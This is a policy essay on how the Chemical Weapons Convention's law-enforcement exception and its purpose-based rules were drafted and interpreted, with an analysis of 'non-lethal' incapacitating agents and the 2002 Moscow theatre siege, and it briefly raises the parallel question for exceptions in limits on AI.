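# How exceptions for permitted uses weaken weapons bans, and what that means for limits on AI

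## How a treaty can ban a weapon and permit its ingredients

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, 193 states have agreed never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Like many weapons bans, it contains carve-outs, clauses that leave a named use, actor or quantity outside the prohibition. One of them allows police to fire tear gas into a crowd, even though soldiers may not fire the same gas at an enemy.

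That rule is now at issue in the war in Ukraine. In February 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, reported on three incidents along the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Two laboratories, working separately, had found CS, a common tear gas, in grenades collected beside dugouts there and in the soil where the grenades had lain. Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemical weapons. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with the OPCW's help, concluded that Russia had used tear gas on Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Eight days later more than thirty states, including every member of the European Union, condemned Russia. Their statement said that Ukraine had documented more than 14,000 cases since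 2022, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Ponad 30 państw potępiło Rosję za stosowanie zakazanych środków chemicznych* (2026).

Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations*, each state "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". A riot control agent is a chemical, such as tear gas, that irritates the senses or briefly disables people. A method of warfare is a means of fighting in armed conflict.

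The main argument for treating law enforcement and war differently is the risk of escalation, as set out in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. Troops who see a cloud drifting towards them cannot know what is in it. As the scholar Richard Price puts it, "you're not going to sit around testing what kind of gas it is". The troops may respond with something deadlier, and each side will then blame the other for starting a chemical war. Police do not face this risk with rioters, who have no nerve gas to use in response.

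Different bodies of law also apply. The law of armed conflict restricts the weapons soldiers may use, but it lets them attack enemy combatants until those combatants surrender or can no longer fight, even if they pose no threat at that moment. Human rights law mainly governs policing and allows lethal force only as a last resort. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that human rights law applies in both peace and war.

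Some critics object to the ban on military use, and others to the exception for police. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, complained in 2003 that American troops were often allowed to shoot a person dead but not to use a riot control agent on him. During the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, critics asked why police were using on citizens a gas that armies had given up. The risk of escalation is a fair answer to Rumsfeld, but it doesn't answer the Ferguson critics, because it only explains why armies shouldn't use tear gas. The case for letting police use it has to rest on the gas being relatively mild and on the limits that human rights law puts on the police.

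### Why the ban turns on purpose

Chlorine was a weapon in the First World War and is an ingredient of many commercial products today. A treaty that outlawed every chemical able to poison people would shut down much of industry and medicine. It would also prevent armies from testing gas masks and detectors against the agents they are meant to block or detect.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the Convention was meant to cover chemicals that nobody had yet invented. A list of forbidden chemicals would have gone out of date, so the drafters chose a purpose-based rule, which depends on what a thing is intended for, over a capability-based rule, which would depend on what the thing can do. The Convention does have three lists of chemicals, called "schedules", but their purpose is to identify what states should declare and inspectors should check. A chemical that appears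 on none of them can still be a chemical weapon.

Article II sets out the rule in steps, starting with the definition of a toxic chemical. In the text that the OPCW publishes, this is any chemical that can kill people or animals, or cause them lasting harm or "temporary incapacitation", by interfering with the workings of a living body. Because the definition includes temporary incapacitation, it covers tear gas, as well as any substance that only puts people to sleep for an hour.

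Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the Convention lists only permitted purposes, not forbidden ones. Any use outside that list is therefore forbidden, even if no negotiator ever thought of it.

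The permitted purposes are four:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes, meaning protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on using the toxicity of a chemical as a method of warfare (a poisonous rocket fuel would qualify);
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes".

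The last of these, Article II.9(d), is the law-enforcement exception. Mark Wheelis observed in *Toxic Chemicals and Law Enforcement* (2008) that it is the only exception on the list that allows someone to use a chemical's toxic properties against people. Police use tear gas on people deliberately, while factories and gas-mask laboratories try to prevent exposure to the poisons they handle.

The words "types and quantities" are the check on all four purposes. Any government can claim good intentions, which are hard to verify from outside. Outsiders can, at least in principle, examine what it stores, how much, and in what kind of container. The same article also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals as weapons, and the OPCW counts each component as a chemical weapon even when the owner stores the parts separately.

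### One drug in three places

A hospital's anaesthetic is a toxic chemical because it can cause temporary incapacitation. It is not a chemical weapon, because the hospital intends it for surgery, a medical purpose, and keeps roughly as much as its patients need.

If an army keeps the same drug in a depot for its field surgeons, the answer is the same as for the hospital. A small sample for developing an antidote would come under protective purposes. If the army means to use the drug on enemy troops, the stock is a chemical weapon, even if the commander hopes the enemy will wake up unharmed. The lawyer Abram Chayes, the biologist Matthew Meselson and R. Justin Smith took this view in their 1994 paper *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. They would bar any use of toxicity against enemy combatants, whatever the motive, partly so that states have no incentive to make self-serving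 claims about their kindness to the enemy.

The police store is the hard case. Suppose a police force wants the drug to make everyone in a building unconscious, both hostages and hostage-takers. That purpose is not medical. In the interview *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement*, the ICRC's chemical weapons expert Neil Davison explains that an anaesthetist assesses one patient's weight, age, allergies and health, gives a specific dose and monitors the patient's breathing throughout. Police cannot do this for a roomful of strangers. Only the law-enforcement exception could make their stock lawful, and Article II does not define "law enforcement". States disagreed for years about which chemicals the phrase covered, until they settled part of the question by vote in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). That decision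 expressly left the other permitted purposes unchanged, so it did not affect the hospital's supply.

Other treaties also apply to the police store. A 2012 ICRC synthesis, which has the same title as Davison's interview, notes that the 1961 and 1971 drug conventions cover several of the anaesthetics and sedatives that governments have considered as weapons. Those conventions limit the drugs to "medical and scientific purposes". This exception is also defined by purpose, and it does not include policing.

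The drug in the police store is an incapacitating agent, a chemical meant to make people unconscious or helpless, usually by acting on the brain. It is not a riot control agent, although both disable people temporarily and police have taken an interest in both. Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical not listed in the schedules that rapidly produces "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" which disappear soon after exposure ends. The Convention has no separate category for incapacitating agents, so they fall under toxic chemicals, the category that also includes sarin. The 2021 decision uses the term "CNS-acting chemicals" for chemicals that act mainly on the central nervous system, and it records the finding of the OPCW's scientific advisers that these do not meet the definition of a riot control agent.

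Tear gas makes people run away, and they normally recover without medical care, whereas an incapacitating agent makes them collapse where they are, at risk of suffocating, and they generally need medical care to recover. The safety margin, which is the gap between the dose that has the wanted effect and the dose that kills, is wide for tear gas and tends to be very small for powerful anaesthetics. The ICRC adds that police tend to use tear gas instead of conventional force, while advocates of incapacitating agents sometimes promote them as a way to make conventional force easier to use afterwards.

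The reporting rules are stricter for milder chemicals than for more dangerous ones. States must declare to the OPCW the name and structural formula of every chemical they hold for riot control. An editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, *"Law Enforcement" and the CWC* (2002), pointed out that no such duty exists for chemicals held for other kinds of law enforcement. The editorial attributed this to haste as negotiators neared their deadline of August 1992.

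### Four kinds of carve-out

The law-enforcement exception is based on purpose. The treaty still covers the chemical but permits it only if the use is really law enforcement and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

A carve-out by actor exempts certain holders whatever they intend. The best-known case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons to most of its members but accepts that five of them have some. The law-enforcement exception in the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on the purpose of the use, not on who the user is. Soldiers may use tear gas to control rioting prisoners of war because that is keeping order. A government that used toxic chemicals against rebel forces in a civil war would break the Convention even if it called the rebels criminals.

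Some treaties exempt a limited quantity of the banned weapon. A retention clause, for example, lets states keep some for training or for developing countermeasures. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar effect because it permits the use of toxic chemicals for protective purposes. Chayes and colleagues thought that this exception might cover a few tear-gas shells for teaching troops to work in contaminated surroundings, but could not cover a stockpile. The convention also excludes plants able to make less than one tonne a year of the relevant chemicals from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility.

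Finally, a treaty may not cover some conduct at all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but left states free to develop, produce and trade it. The Hague Declaration of 1899 against bullets that expand in the body likewise applies only to war. Police in New York, France and several Swiss cantons use expanding bullets, and the declaration does not limit the number or type they hold.

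The kind of carve-out a clause creates can matter a good deal. In the early 1990s some American officials held that the Convention's only restriction on riot control agents was the sentence in Article I about methods of warfare. That reading would make the treatment of tear gas something close to a limit on scope. A state could fill howitzer shells with it and stockpile them, so long as it never fired them in a war. Chayes and colleagues applied Article II to the same shells. Tear gas causes temporary incapacitation, so it is a toxic chemical and the general purpose criterion applies. A stockpile of howitzer shells has no peaceful use, and protective training would need only a handful. No other military use comes to mind that would not be a method of warfare. Law enforcement does not justify the stockpile either, because police do not own howitzers. The stockpile is therefore a chemical weapon,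 and the state must declare and destroy it.

The officials' one real argument was that the separate sentence in Article I would be superfluous if the general purpose criterion already covered tear gas. Chayes and colleagues replied that the drafters had almost certainly added the sentence to settle an old dispute, because the United States had maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas at all. Their reading seems better because it follows the definitions as written, and the officials' reading would have let states do anything with a whole class of artillery ammunition except fire it.

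### The question

Nobody could have negotiated a chemical weapons ban that forced hospitals to close, and the Convention has achieved a lot even with its exceptions. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. But Chayes and colleagues feared that states would treat one another's claims about "law enforcement" as self-serving, and that this suspicion would revive the arms-building the treaty was meant to end. The ICRC feared that developing chemicals for the police would lead back to developing them for war. Whether either has happened is an empirical question, and some kinds of exception may do more damage than others.

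The same question arises for artificial intelligence, which also has many lawful uses and for which people who want limits also want exceptions. Governments are discussing rules on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments and AI companies are also considering limits on systems that could help with, for example, a cyberattack. Armies want exceptions for defence, police forces for policing, and researchers for research. The question is whether such exceptions weaken a weapons ban and, if so, whether they would weaken limits on AI in the same way.

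## The law-enforcement exception and its rival readings

In March 1992 the draft Convention permitted toxic chemicals for "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes". By 22 June the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) permitted them for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and that wording went into the treaty. The change meant that "domestic" limited only riot control rather than law enforcement as a whole, and it made riot control one example of law enforcement among others that the treaty does not list.

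Loose wording matters more in the law-enforcement clause than in the clause on farming or medicine, because police use chemicals on people deliberately. The Biological Weapons Convention has no law-enforcement clause, as the ICRC notes, so police may not use any biological agent as a weapon.

### How the wording came about

The dispute behind the clause was mainly about using tear gas in war. In 1984 the United States proposed excluding from the Convention any non-lethal chemical that a state used at home for law enforcement and riot control. Australia made a similar proposal in March 1992. An editorial in the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), warned that such an exemption would free these chemicals from every limit in the treaty, including limits on their use in battle. The editorial set out some narrower options. One would exempt only domestic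 uses. Another would add uses in places under a state's clear and direct control, which would cover rioting prisoners of war. A third would also allow a few missions elsewhere, such as rescuing downed aircrews.

Neither government seems to have wanted unrestricted use in war. Since 1975 an executive order had confined American forces to a few defensive uses of tear gas. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), Meselson called it ironic that the American proposal would give other armies a freedom that American troops did not have. He also expected states to disagree about which chemicals the proposal covered, since police practice varies between countries and "non-lethal" is hard to define. Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, disagreed with him at the same hearing, arguing that the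 Senate and the executive branch had already accepted in 1975 that some limited military uses were reasonable.

Negotiators came close to agreement only in the last week of the talks. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the talks issued on 26 June, delegations had come to agree that the treaty should ban any method of warfare that depends on toxicity. They added the sentence in Article I about riot control agents, and then had to define "riot control agent" because Article II defines all the important terms in Article I. "Law enforcement" does not appear in Article I, and nobody defined it.

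In *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson (1994) attribute the exception's vagueness to a hurried bargain. A minority of states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals that went beyond customary police practice. Others wanted to keep the word "domestic" to exclude uses like that of tear gas by the United States in Vietnam. One state, which the paper does not name, needed to protect its practice of executing prisoners with toxic chemicals, as in lethal injection. The deadline was August, and negotiators had no time to agree on anything clearer.

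Some participants in a 2012 expert meeting gave a different account, recorded in the ICRC's *Incapacitating Chemical Agents* (2013). They said that the negotiators had considered only riot control agents and executions, and that nobody had raised incapacitating agents as police weapons. The two accounts may be compatible, because the minority of states could have wanted wider uses for tear gas without having new chemicals in mind. But the issue was already public, since the March 1992 editorial had reported that police and armies were trying to develop chemicals that immobilise people, and that some police forces had fired such chemicals from dart guns.

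### Which chemicals may the police use?

The Convention bars police from using anything on Schedule 1, the list that includes nerve agents such as sarin. An annex restricts those chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. Police are clearly allowed to use riot control agents. The dispute is about chemicals that fall into neither group, including incapacitating agents.

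On the strictest reading, riot control agents are the only chemicals police may use. Adolf von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the final negotiations, is one of its defenders. According to Alexander Kelle's summary at the ICRC meeting, von Wagner takes "law enforcement" to describe the conditions under which police may carry out riot control. He accepts that a state may also execute prisoners with other chemicals, but he regards this as a special case that cannot justify a wider reading.

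Chayes and colleagues reach the same list of chemicals by different reasoning, in guidelines reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). They argue from the rule on types and quantities that a chemical is of a type that fits law enforcement only if it meets the definition of a riot control agent. Otherwise, each state could decide for itself what counted as law enforcement, and the general purpose criterion would have little force. They also rely on human rights law, which forbids governments to punish people without a fair trial. Their one exception is for carrying out a court's sentence on "a natural person", words they added so that no government could claim to be "sentencing" an ethnic group.

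Germany wrote this reading into law in 1994. Its police and armed forces may use only riot control agents for law enforcement, according to *Toxic Chemicals for Law Enforcement* (2013), a paper Germany submitted to the OPCW. Britain's position is less clear. Its foreign ministry told Parliament in 1992 that only riot control agents were allowed, but in 2009 the foreign secretary wrote that the treatment of incapacitating chemicals might need greater clarity. One participant in the 2012 meeting said Britain had never formally reviewed or changed its policy.

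The lawyer David Fidler (2005), in *The meaning of Moscow*, thinks that the strict reading is wrong, for four reasons:

- The Convention lets states execute prisoners with chemicals that are not riot control agents, as even the strict readers admit.
- Article II exempts "toxic chemicals" intended for a permitted purpose. It does not say "riot control agents", although the drafters had defined that term a few paragraphs later.
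- The annex keeps Schedule 1 chemicals from the police but places no similar bar on Schedules 2 and 3. A riot control agent by definition appears on no schedule, so the treaty seems to leave room for other chemicals.
- Russia used a derivative of the anaesthetic fentanyl to end the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, and other member states acquiesced.

The argument based on the Moscow incident is the weakest. States' later conduct helps interpret a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning, and their silence after one emergency is poor evidence of agreement. Fidler concedes that a single incident cannot settle the question. Von Wagner considers the Russian action a violation and argues that repeated violations do not make the conduct lawful.

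Fidler's points about the text are much harder to answer. In a June 1992 note, the chairman attributed the definition of a riot control agent to the new ban on using such agents in war, which suggests that the drafters did not write it as a list of what police may hold. However, a participant in the 2012 meeting recalled that the definition was also meant to separate these agents clearly from other toxic chemicals, so that the ban would also hold outside war. The exception for executions is also awkward for the strict readers, because Article II never mentions executions and they have to supply the limits themselves. Fidler's reading seems to fit the words better, but the strict reading better fits the treaty's stated aim of excluding "completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons", which is the best argument for it.

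Fidler finds a limit on what police may use in the words "types and quantities". In his view, the harder it is to control a chemical's effects, the more suspect its use. Where police can control neither the dose nor the conditions of exposure, they may use an incapacitating agent only in an extreme situation, when lives are in urgent danger and less violent means have failed. They must also take every precaution and provide immediate medical care. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, proposed a similar sliding scale to OPCW member states. Except for executions, it would rule out most chemicals with unpredictable and potentially lethal effects. The Center also suggested that states declare everything on Schedules 2 and 3 unsuitable for law enforcement.

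Kelle objects that somebody has to decide when a situation is extreme enough. In practice, the government that wants to use the chemical will make that decision in a hurry.

The loosest reading allows any chemical outside Schedule 1 for whatever a government calls law enforcement. Warnings against this reading are easier to find than defences of it. Chayes and colleagues discuss it as a claim that states might make, and Meselson and Perry Robinson posed it as a question. A 2012 NATO doctrine came close to adopting it, stating that incapacitating agents are not legally chemical agents "when used for law enforcement purposes", without mentioning type or quantity. The reading cannot be right, because Article II applies the limit on types and quantities to every permitted purpose. It would also let police use Schedule 3 chemicals, which include phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War.

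### What states have to report

The duty to declare riot control agents was another compromise. According to the chairman's note, some delegations resisted declaring them at all, while others wanted toxicity data and details of the munitions. Under the final text, a state must update its list of agents within 30 days of any change, but it does not have to report how much it has or which munitions it has filled with them.

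The duty to declare does not cover other law-enforcement chemicals. A police force that held tear gas, and also an anaesthetic for hostage rescues, would therefore have to declare the tear gas but could keep the anaesthetic secret, as long as it did not intend to use the anaesthetic on rioters.

By 2010 about 130 member states had declared riot control agents and 46 had declared that they had none, according to figures Perry Robinson gave the ICRC meeting. Eleven had declared CR, a stronger irritant than ordinary tear gas. Britain's military holds CR for counter-terrorism, and British police do not use it on crowds. CR still meets the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, so Britain declares it. If Britain held a sedative for the same purpose, the treaty would not require Britain to disclose it.

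The gap fits the strict reading fairly well, since negotiators who expected police to use only riot control agents had no reason to ask about anything else. But *"Law Enforcement" and the CWC* attributes the gap to a shortage of time, which would also explain it, so the gap is weak evidence of what they intended.

The gap is a serious problem for Fidler's reading, which depends on whether the type and quantity of a chemical suit the purpose. Other states cannot judge this if they do not know what the chemical is. Chayes and colleagues also thought developing countries, many of which could not make such advanced chemicals, would see the treaty's failure to regulate those chemicals as a double standard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposed that states declare the types and quantities of all their law-enforcement chemicals. That would have made Fidler's limit easier to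 check, but participants in the 2012 meeting knew of no state initiative to extend the reporting rules, even for riot control agents.

One reply is that the ambiguity matters less than it seems, because other laws already restrict these chemicals. The ICRC itself argues that human rights law and the drug conventions leave "little room, if any" for police to use any chemicals except riot control agents. Arms Control Law's *Incapacitating Chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) objects that this argument undercuts the ICRC's concern about a slide back to chemical warfare. If several bodies of law already forbid nearly all such use, states would have to break several treaties openly for that to happen, so the ambiguity is not very dangerous.

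This is a fair criticism of how the ICRC put its case, but it leaves out the difference between using a weapon and owning one. Human rights law mainly governs when police may use force, and the drug conventions restrict possession only of the drugs they list. A permissive reading of the Chemical Weapons Convention would therefore let a government develop a new, unlisted drug and fill munitions with it for an emergency that might never come, even if any later use might be unlawful.

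### Where law enforcement ends

The readings above concern which chemicals are allowed. States also have to know which operations count as law enforcement, which is hard to decide when police work and war overlap.

#### A hostage rescue

Suppose that members of a rebel army seize a building in the capital, far from the fighting, and take everyone inside hostage. Cordula Droege, an ICRC lawyer, described two views of such a case at the ICRC meeting. If the rescue is part of the war, soldiers may generally kill the hostage-takers without first trying to arrest them, but they may not use tear gas or an incapacitating agent. If it is law enforcement, they may use tear gas, but they must plan for arrests, kill only as a last resort and investigate any deaths. A government that wants to use tear gas must therefore accept stricter rules on shooting.

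An incapacitating agent would be lawful only on the second view, and only if the Convention allows police to use more than riot control agents. The main drawback of the strict reading is that it forbids the agent even if the government has good reason to think that an assault with guns alone would kill more hostages. Fidler would allow the agent as a last resort, but states may then prepare for such a rescue by developing the agent, storing it and training people to use it.

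#### A prison riot in occupied territory

Fidler agrees with Chayes and colleagues that an occupying army's guards may use tear gas on rioting prisoners. The March 1992 wording, which put "domestic" before "law enforcement", would have made this doubtful.

The two readings differ over stronger chemicals. Fidler thinks that drugging a detainee without consent or medical need is normally degrading treatment and may amount to torture. He allows a possible exception for detainees who pose an immediate, violent threat, such as rioters. He also thinks that soldiers doing police work abroad might not be limited to riot control agents in extreme situations, although he notes that no state has ever claimed such a right. His reading might therefore allow an army to take incapacitating agents into occupied territory in rare cases, while the strict reading never would.

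If the riot spreads to the streets and fighters join the crowd, even tear gas becomes a problem, because soldiers may use it on the civilians but not on the fighters, and the gas would reach both. Droege suggested that the realistic course might be to apply police rules to everyone, because those rules restrict force more tightly. But troops would then be using gas on enemy fighters, which the Convention forbids.

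#### Peacekeeping

One participant in the 2012 meeting asked about troops who are handing out food when the crowd turns violent. Another suggested looking at their mandate, because if it includes defending the food, they are probably enforcing the law and may use tear gas. Chayes and colleagues would also require the United Nations to authorise the chemicals specifically, and would not accept a general phrase such as "all necessary means". Fidler would accept either the host state's request or a Security Council mandate, so long as the troops use the gas only on noncombatants. Germany decided to equip its peacekeepers with riot control agents after mobs attacked monasteries in Kosovo in 2004. Its strict reading of the exception limits which chemicals may be used, but evidently not where they may be used.

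The United States claims a broader right to use tear gas. When the Senate approved the Convention, it attached a condition that allows its use in peacekeeping under a Security Council mandate and forbids the president to alter the 1975 executive order (quoted in Arms Control Law's *'Tear-gas': authorised at home, banned in war?*, 2020). Fidler rejects the American position that peacekeepers may use tear gas on combatants. The order also permits tear gas against attackers who hide behind civilians. Chayes and colleagues consider this a breach of the Convention, because depriving an enemy of cover serves a military aim even when the motive is to spare the civilians.

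#### Counter-insurgency at home

Chayes and colleagues read the treaty to mean that nothing counts as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare, so a government cannot bring a civil war under the exception by calling the rebels criminals. They describe war as fighting on a comparatively large scale between forces with some internal organisation or discipline. This test is fairly clear once rebels hold a province, but less clear in the early months, when the government may still call them a gang.

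The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation would exclude from the law-enforcement exception action against groups that control enough territory to mount sustained military operations, and against groups engaged in "protracted, non-terrorist armed violence". The word "non-terrorist" weakens the second part of this test, since governments commonly call rebels terrorists.

Under the strict reading, a government that misjudges or abuses this boundary will have tear gas to misuse, which would still be a breach and risk escalation. Under Fidler's reading, it may also have a stock of incapacitating agents that it acquired lawfully for hostage rescues and that other states have never had a chance to examine.

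## "Non-lethal": what the label claims and what doses do

Governments that want incapacitating agents usually call them "non-lethal". The word can mean that the user does not intend to kill, that the weapon seldom kills, or that it cannot kill. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, often without noticing.

The US Department of Defense's 1996 definition, which Fidler quotes, is mainly about intent. It covers weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate while minimising deaths and permanent injuries. A weapon could meet that definition and still kill many people, as long as its designers had tried to limit deaths. NATO's 1999 policy also requires "a low probability of fatality", without giving a figure. The Pentagon's Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate did give figures, saying that a non-lethal chemical weapon should incapacitate 98% of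 the people it is aimed at and kill fewer than 0.5%. Russia's health minister made the strongest claim in October 2002, days after his government had used a gas on a theatre full of hostages, when he said that such compounds "cannot provoke a fatal outcome", according to CBS News' *Russia IDs Theater Gas*.

No drug that makes people unconscious fits the minister's meaning, because a large enough dose will kill. The chair of Britain's Chemical Defence Advisory Board made this point in the 1960s, and added that nobody plans a chemical attack with the main aim of "avoiding overhitting". A claim about intent may well be true, but we can't use it to estimate how many people will die.

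The claim that a "non-lethal" weapon seldom kills depends on how many deaths count as few. In the 1960s, developers of incapacitating agents for war generally accepted a death rate of up to 2%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. More recent military requirements have ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and the Center infers from reactions to the Moscow siege that some people would accept 15% in some circumstances. The ICRC puts the lethality of firearms in combat at 15–25%, so a chemical that killed one person in six would be about as deadly as firearms in combat.

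### Why the safety margin shrinks outside a clinic

Pharmacologists commonly express a drug's safety margin as the dose that would kill half of a group divided by the dose that would have the wanted effect on half of it. According to *Beware the Siren's Song* (Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis, 2003), this ratio is typically between 5 and 10 for the sedatives and anaesthetics now in use when the aim is unconsciousness, and rarely above 20.

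Hospitals can work with such a small margin because they control almost everything else. They have the patient fast beforehand, so there is less in the stomach to inhale. They adjust the dose to the patient and watch the patient's breathing. They also keep countermeasures ready and go on monitoring after the patient wakes. A security force that releases a drug into a room has none of these safeguards, so several things go wrong at once.

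The drug does not spread evenly through a room, so some people inhale much more than others. People also differ in how much they can tolerate. In a hostage rescue, the captors are likely to be young, healthy and alert, so stopping them takes a high dose, while the hostages may include children, the elderly and people with asthma or heart disease. Any dose that reliably stops the captors is therefore likely to be too much for some hostages.

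People who collapse go on inhaling the drug until a rescuer arrives, and they can suffocate if the tongue blocks the throat.

The need for speed adds to the danger. A rescue team has to incapacitate an armed captor almost at once, whereas a surgeon can wait a few minutes for an anaesthetic to work. Klotz and colleagues point out that when a dose is large enough to work that fast, the drug keeps building up in the brain after the person is unconscious. The team also has reason to err on the high side, since too little endangers its own members and too much mostly harms other people.

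For these reasons, Wheelis argued in 2008 that a chemical may count as an incapacitant in a laboratory but not in the field. Animal tests can also mislead. Klotz and colleagues describe a drug whose safety margin is 25,000 for pain relief in rats but appears to be barely above 1 for unconsciousness in humans.

### The 2003 model

Klotz and colleagues built a simple model to estimate how many people a "non-lethal" chemical would kill. They assumed that the drug incapacitates by binding to one kind of receptor and kills by binding to another. They also assumed that the share of receptors the drug occupies is roughly the share of people it affects, and that the drug has had time to reach a steady level in the body. The share of people affected is then the dose divided by the sum of the dose and the half-effect dose (the dose that would affect half of them).

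If an imaginary drug had a safety margin of 1,000, far better than any known anaesthetic, and one unit incapacitated half the people in a room, 1,000 units would kill half. In a simple model, the share of people affected is the dose divided by the sum of that dose and the dose that affects half. Incapacitating 99% of people would then take 99 units (99/100), which would kill 9% (99/1,099). In a hall of 1,000 people, 990 would be incapacitated and about 90 would die.

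A user who settled for incapacitating 90% would need only 9 units, and fewer than 1% would die. But that would leave 100 people in the hall awake, and some of them might be holding detonators. Most of the deaths come from raising the dose to incapacitate the last few people. To meet the Pentagon's standard of 98% incapacitated and under 0.5% dead, a drug would need a margin of about 9,750.

Klotz and colleagues compare the 9% with death rates among casualties of other weapons: about 35% for firearms in combat, 20% for shells, 10% for grenades and 7% for gas in the First World War. The comparison is rough, because the ICRC's figure for firearms is much lower. It also leaves out how many people each weapon reaches, since a gas affects everyone in the room, including people a marksman would try not to hit.

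Klotz and colleagues think their model, if anything, understates the deaths, because it ignores most of the problems of using a drug in the field. They concede that the curves would be steeper if a drug had no effect until it had occupied most of the receptors. This matters more than they allow, because if both curves were twice as steep, the imaginary drug could incapacitate 99% of the people and kill only about 0.01%. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence against some future drug with a very large safety margin, and the ICRC has warned that advances in neuroscience may make feasible what now seems impossible.

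For existing drugs the argument is much stronger. With a margin of 10, about half the people would die even on the steeper curves. Russian researchers reached a similar conclusion at a 2005 symposium on non-lethal weapons. They said that if a rescue absolutely required 95% effectiveness, there was "no chance to eliminate hard consequences and fatalities".

### The Moscow theatre siege

The fullest account of the siege is in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a case brought by more than sixty people, nearly all of them survivors or relatives of the dead. On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than forty Chechen separatists with machine guns and explosives seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow and took more than 900 people hostage. They wired the building with bombs, placed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages, and demanded that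 Russian troops leave Chechnya. Over the next two days they let some hostages go and killed five people, three of whom had entered the theatre from outside.

Early on 26 October, security forces released a gas into the auditorium. Within about ten minutes most of the people there were unconscious. Special forces stormed the building and killed forty of the attackers, shooting most of the suicide bombers as they lay unconscious. The bombs in the auditorium did not go off.

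More than 730 hostages came out alive. By the end of the year investigators had counted 129 dead, including three who had been shot. Prosecutors later attributed 125 deaths to the storming, or 14% of the 912 hostages in their count. Klotz and colleagues calculated a death rate of 17% from early figures of 127 dead out of 750.

They present this as what their model would predict, but the two don't match closely. Their 9% is for a drug with a margin of 1,000, and they believe the Moscow gas had a far smaller one. For a margin of 10, their formula predicts that a dose able to incapacitate 99% of people would kill about 91%. The actual toll was far lower, perhaps partly because the dose was too small to incapacitate everyone (some hostages stayed conscious and walked out) and because doctors saved some of the others. The siege confirms that such a gas can kill a large share of the people it is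 meant to save, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

#### What was in the gas

The authorities' first statement to the press did not mention gas. Four days after the storming, the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the gas was based on fentanyl, an opiate anaesthetic. Doctors said knowing this earlier could have helped them save hostages, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2002). Shevchenko insisted that the gas had killed people only because they were already hungry, dehydrated, short of oxygen and under severe stress, as reported in North Caucasus Weekly's *…Cause of Death*. In 2003 Russia's security service, the FSB, described the gas as a "special mixture" of fentanyl derivatives, but it never gave the formula, even to the official investigators.

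Outside evidence came ten years after the siege, in *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012). Scientists tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third, and found a mixture of two anaesthetics. Both belong to the fentanyl family, which fits what the FSB had said. The scientists attributed the 125 deaths to the combination of the gas and inadequate medical care.

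Russian prosecutors took much the same view as Shevchenko, finding no "direct causal link" between the gas and the deaths. The judges in Strasbourg disagreed, finding it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died of existing illnesses at almost the same time and place. None of the hostages had died of illness during three days of captivity. The government had also told the court that it set the dose for an "average person" and expected some losses, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gas was harmless.

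#### The medical care

The rescuers had prepared for an explosion. The authorities had sent the hospitals mostly extra surgeons, but the victims needed toxicologists. They had also brought in bulldozers and trucks, which later got in the way of the ambulances. Most of the medics and rescue workers learned about the gas only at the scene, from colleagues or from the victims' symptoms, and one paramedic heard about it from a newspaper reporter who had climbed onto her bus.

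The mass evacuation began at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas was released. Rescuers laid most of the unconscious hostages on their backs, where they could choke on their tongues or vomit. Several medics said they had too little antidote. Nobody marked the people who had been injected, so some may have had two injections and others none. City buses carried many victims to hospital, and one paramedic had 22 patients in her care without drugs or equipment. One hospital received 213 patients in half an hour, while the hospital next to the theatre took far fewer than it had prepared for.

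Many of those who died were still alive when they left the auditorium. Of the 60 whose time of death appears in the medical files, 24 died between 8 and 8.30 a.m., at least two and a half hours after security forces released the gas. The forensic reports for 58 of the dead contained no information about medical help.

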